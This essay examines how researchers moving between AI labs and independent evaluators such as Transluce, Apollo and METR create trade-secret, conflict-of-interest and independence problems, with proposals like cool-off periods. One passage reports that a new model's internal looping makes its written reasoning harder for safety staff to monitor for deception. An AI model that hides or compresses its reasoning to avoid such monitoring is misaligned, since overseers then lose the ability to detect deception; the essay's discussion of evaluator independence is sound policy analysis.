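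| Trade secret law | Taking, using or revealing valuable secrets, even without a contract | Applies | Applies |

Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left to start a company that Uber bought. He was free to take his general knowledge of how to build a self-driving car, but he had also downloaded thousands of internal files before leaving, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

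An interpretability researcher can take to a new job her skill at training autoencoders, her habit of testing code on a tiny model first, and anything her employer has published. She can't take unpublished code, an autoencoder trained on a private model, or the results of a secret experiment. Courts are reluctant to block the new job just because she knows these things. Under a 2016 US federal law, that knowledge alone isn't a sufficient reason, and California courts reject the argument that she would inevitably use it.

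Failed experiments are a harder case because US trade secret law can protect the knowledge that a method doesn't work, if that knowledge was expensive to obtain and would benefit competitors. A researcher who tells her new team to skip an idea may therefore be breaking the law if she learned that it fails from her former employer's confidential experiments.

Confidentiality rules restrict people leaving labs more than people joining them, because labs keep more secrets than outside organizations do. Someone who left Anthropic for Transluce could not discuss most of her work on Claude.

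OpenAI once went much further, with an exit agreement that forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement in 2024 and is quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. A researcher bound by the agreement could hardly have published a critical assessment of OpenAI from a new job. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI had removed these clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

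### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. By their accounts, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, the company gave them different reasons. It told Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. It told Balesni that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied.

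Wang was told that she had been dismissed for using an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outsiders. OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on October 9, a day after the three fired researchers published a letter to its safety committees. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accused them of violating clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but didn't say what the breach was. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

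The three researchers blamed their firing on a dispute over models' written reasoning, which safety staff read for signs of deception. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, can pass information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so it needs to write less. OpenAI's safety document reported that its reasoning had become substantially harder for people to monitor. The three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep such reasoning readable. Balesni said this work required talking to outsiders every day. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

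Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's investigators may have found a real violation, and its managers may have been less forgiving because the people involved were persistent critics. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing what information it thinks they mishandled. In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

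Balesni's case also shows how little a recruit may be able to change. He was known for his work on monitoring written reasoning when he came from Apollo, and at OpenAI he argued for protecting such monitoring. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter that this protection needs an industry-wide commitment, but the company had already released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Wang's warning that remaining employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not formally pull back, since it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations the next month. Informal contact is more vulnerable. OpenAI's policy protects employees who raise concerns and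 recognizes their right to report to government agencies, but a technical chat with a friend at Goodfire is neither raising a concern nor reporting to an agency.

If employees become more cautious, they will probably keep listening to outsiders but tell them less. Nick Cammarata could still tell someone at OpenAI about Goodfire's results before publishing them, as he apparently did in 2026. The OpenAI employee would take a bigger risk by replying that her team had tried the same thing on an unreleased model. Outside researchers would lose the answers that help them choose problems a lab cares about.

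### What a small organization loses

If a lab with fifty interpretability researchers hires one of Transluce's roughly twenty employees, the lab's team grows by 2% and Transluce shrinks by about 5%. If that person led a project with two junior colleagues, the project may stop, while the lab gets one more person with skills it already had.

When a researcher leaves, the colleagues she leaves behind also lose a collaborator. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, 2018) studied US inventors whose co-inventors died young. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patent output was about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. A researcher who moves to a nearby lab should be less of a loss, because she can still answer questions. But the lab's confidentiality rules and her new workload would limit how much she could keep working with her old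 team.

Replacing someone is even harder during on-site work. Transluce can send only people OpenAI has approved, and the pilot lasts six weeks. If one of them quit in the second week, the pilot might be over before Transluce could find a substitute and get OpenAI's approval.

Higher pay at the labs makes such losses likely. Transluce's appeal for $11 million a year works out to $550,000 for each of 20 employees, which has to cover computing and rent as well as salaries. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large awards may inflate that average, but for most people choosing between the two, working at Transluce would probably mean a large pay cut.

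Goodfire can compete better because it can offer shares. Shares worth $500,000 in February 2026 would have been worth more than $2 million at the price OpenAI reportedly offered, if new investment hadn't diluted them. This gives its staff a financial reason to stay, which may be part of why none is known to have gone to a lab.

Apollo lost its parameter decomposition work to Goodfire when Lee Sharkey moved there. Apollo mainly tests models, so it may have been willing to give up that project. The same departure could have severely damaged an organization whose main work was interpretability.

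Former employees inside a lab can help the organization they left by explaining its work to people who would never read the papers, or by telling it which of its tools are too slow for a real training run, if the lab lets them. But the patent studies found such benefits mainly when people moved to another region, so Transluce would probably lose more than it gained if a senior researcher went to OpenAI, which is in the same city.

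### How a future job can affect an assessment

An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab may write a gentler report about it. Let D be the extra pay she would earn there and Δp the amount by which a gentle report raises her chance of getting the job. Her expected gain from being gentle is

Δp × D

Suppose a lab would pay an outside researcher $1 million a year more than she earns now, for four years. If a gentle report on the lab raises her chances of being hired there by five percentage points, her expected gain is $200,000. Even if she isn't corrupt, she may give the lab the benefit of the doubt on a close call.

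Credit rating agencies are a good comparison because their analysts sometimes take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared those analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered.

But Δp can also be negative if employers prefer people who have shown that they can find serious problems. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later left for private law firms, though there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. Balesni's career fits the more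 hopeful pattern, since his work contributed to Apollo's critical report on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI later employed him.

Embedded assessors resemble the rating analysts more than the SEC's lawyers, who mostly went to firms that defend companies and not to the companies they had pursued. An assessor at OpenAI works among her potential employers for weeks, so they will see how good she is but also how much trouble she causes.

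### Conflicts that a checklist can miss

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. One question on its checklist is whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that a person who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

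He gives real examples. One of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic in October 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist did not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

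None of this shows that the evaluators were lenient. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR revealed the conflict even though the checklist didn't capture it. Readers could take the conflict into account, but they couldn't know how the report would have read with someone else in that person's place.

The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AI evaluators could easily disclose their ties to labs over the same period, but excluding everyone who had worked for a lab in that time would be much harder, because so few people work full-time on interpretability. Under a rule for US heart disease guidelines, which Bak-Coleman also cites, experts with a relevant industry tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluation team could adopt a similar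 compromise by letting a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's tests work while others decide whether the tests are good enough.

Ties to a competitor can matter too. If Anthropic still has its small stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it when assessing OpenAI but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. Goodfire had announced the investment, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and decided it was acceptable.

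The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that labs don't own or govern and for payment that never depends on the findings. These conditions mostly concern organizations, so an evaluator could meet all of them while a colleague was applying for a job at the lab. The letter's general call to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest would have to cover that case.

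### Who pays Transluce and Apollo

Donations from employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%) made up more than a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Transluce counts only donors who worked for the company when they gave, so the 32% would not include a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still owned its stock.

Transluce's policy rules out funding that would let donors edit its reports, but donors could still stop giving. If one person gave most of the 32%, Transluce might worry about offending that person, whereas losing one of fifty small donors would matter less. The policy requires Transluce to disclose the total share but not the number of donors.

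The donations complicate Transluce's work at OpenAI, because more than five times as much of its revenue came from employees of OpenAI's rival. Any influence from those donors might make Transluce harsher on OpenAI. Transluce promises to disclose funding from a developer's competitors and their employees when it publishes an evaluation, so its OpenAI report should at least mention the donations.

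Transluce's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to report possible conflicts when they evaluate a system for public accountability. At a minimum, it bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating its systems. A spouse's or dependent's financial interest counts too. For other conflicts, such as a job offer or a close friendship, Transluce can recuse the person or have someone else check their work, but recusal isn't automatic.

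Recusal works for one employee with OpenAI shares because a colleague can take her place. It can't resolve the conflict created by the donations, since they pay for everyone's work. Transluce could rely less on those donations by finding other donors or by charging labs for its assessments, though charging labs would create a different conflict.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market rates. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It recuses people from evaluations of organizations in which they have a financial interest. A lab that disliked Apollo's findings could still decline to hire it again.

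Neither contracts nor donations make an evaluator fully independent of the industry. Apollo's conflict of interest is easier to see because a contract has a date and a known purpose. Donations leave Transluce freer to choose what to investigate, but readers may not be able to identify the donors whose influence they have to judge.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties can damage public trust even if everyone behaves well. He quotes METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic look worse than a job someone left years ago. Many people would probably also hesitate over the 32%, though the lack of editorial control might reassure some.

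### Cool-off periods

OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period is a set time during which a person may not move between an assessor and the lab, or may not work on that lab's assessment. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before approving them. This screening may catch real problems, but it lets OpenAI decide which conflicts matter in an assessment of itself.

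US law already imposes a cooling-off period when auditors go to work for their clients. Since 2002, an accounting firm generally can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The auditor may take the job, but her former firm loses the client for a time. A similar rule for AI could require Transluce to stop assessing OpenAI for a while if OpenAI hired a Transluce employee who had worked on its assessment within the previous year.

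That design would also suit California, where a contract that simply barred the assessor from taking a job at OpenAI would probably be void. A promise by OpenAI not to hire her might be easier to defend. But US antitrust authorities have sued technology companies over broad agreements not to recruit each other's staff, so the promise would have to cover only the people who did the assessment and last only for a reasonable period.

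A year's delay would weaken an assessor's temptation to go easy on the lab but not remove it, because a job that starts next year may still pay $1 million more. Requiring the lab to disclose every job approach made by either side during the work, in addition to the delay, would help more. The assessor could then step aside before the report was finished. If she waited until after publication to start talking to the lab about a job, only the delay would apply.

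Labs have reasons to restrict evaluators' movements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes discussions about preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and about having lab employees watch them as they work. The first measure would protect secrets but tie up a small organization's best people. If Transluce had only three employees with the right experience, sending them to OpenAI would leave nobody qualified to send to Anthropic at the same time.

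A rule against hiring assessors would give small organizations a protection that California's employment law does not. OpenAI will get to know Transluce's embedded researchers better than almost anyone else it might recruit, and without a cool-off period it could use the six-week pilot to evaluate them as hires. A cool-off period would give Transluce time to finish its report, and perhaps the follow-up planned for early 2027, before it had to match OpenAI's pay.
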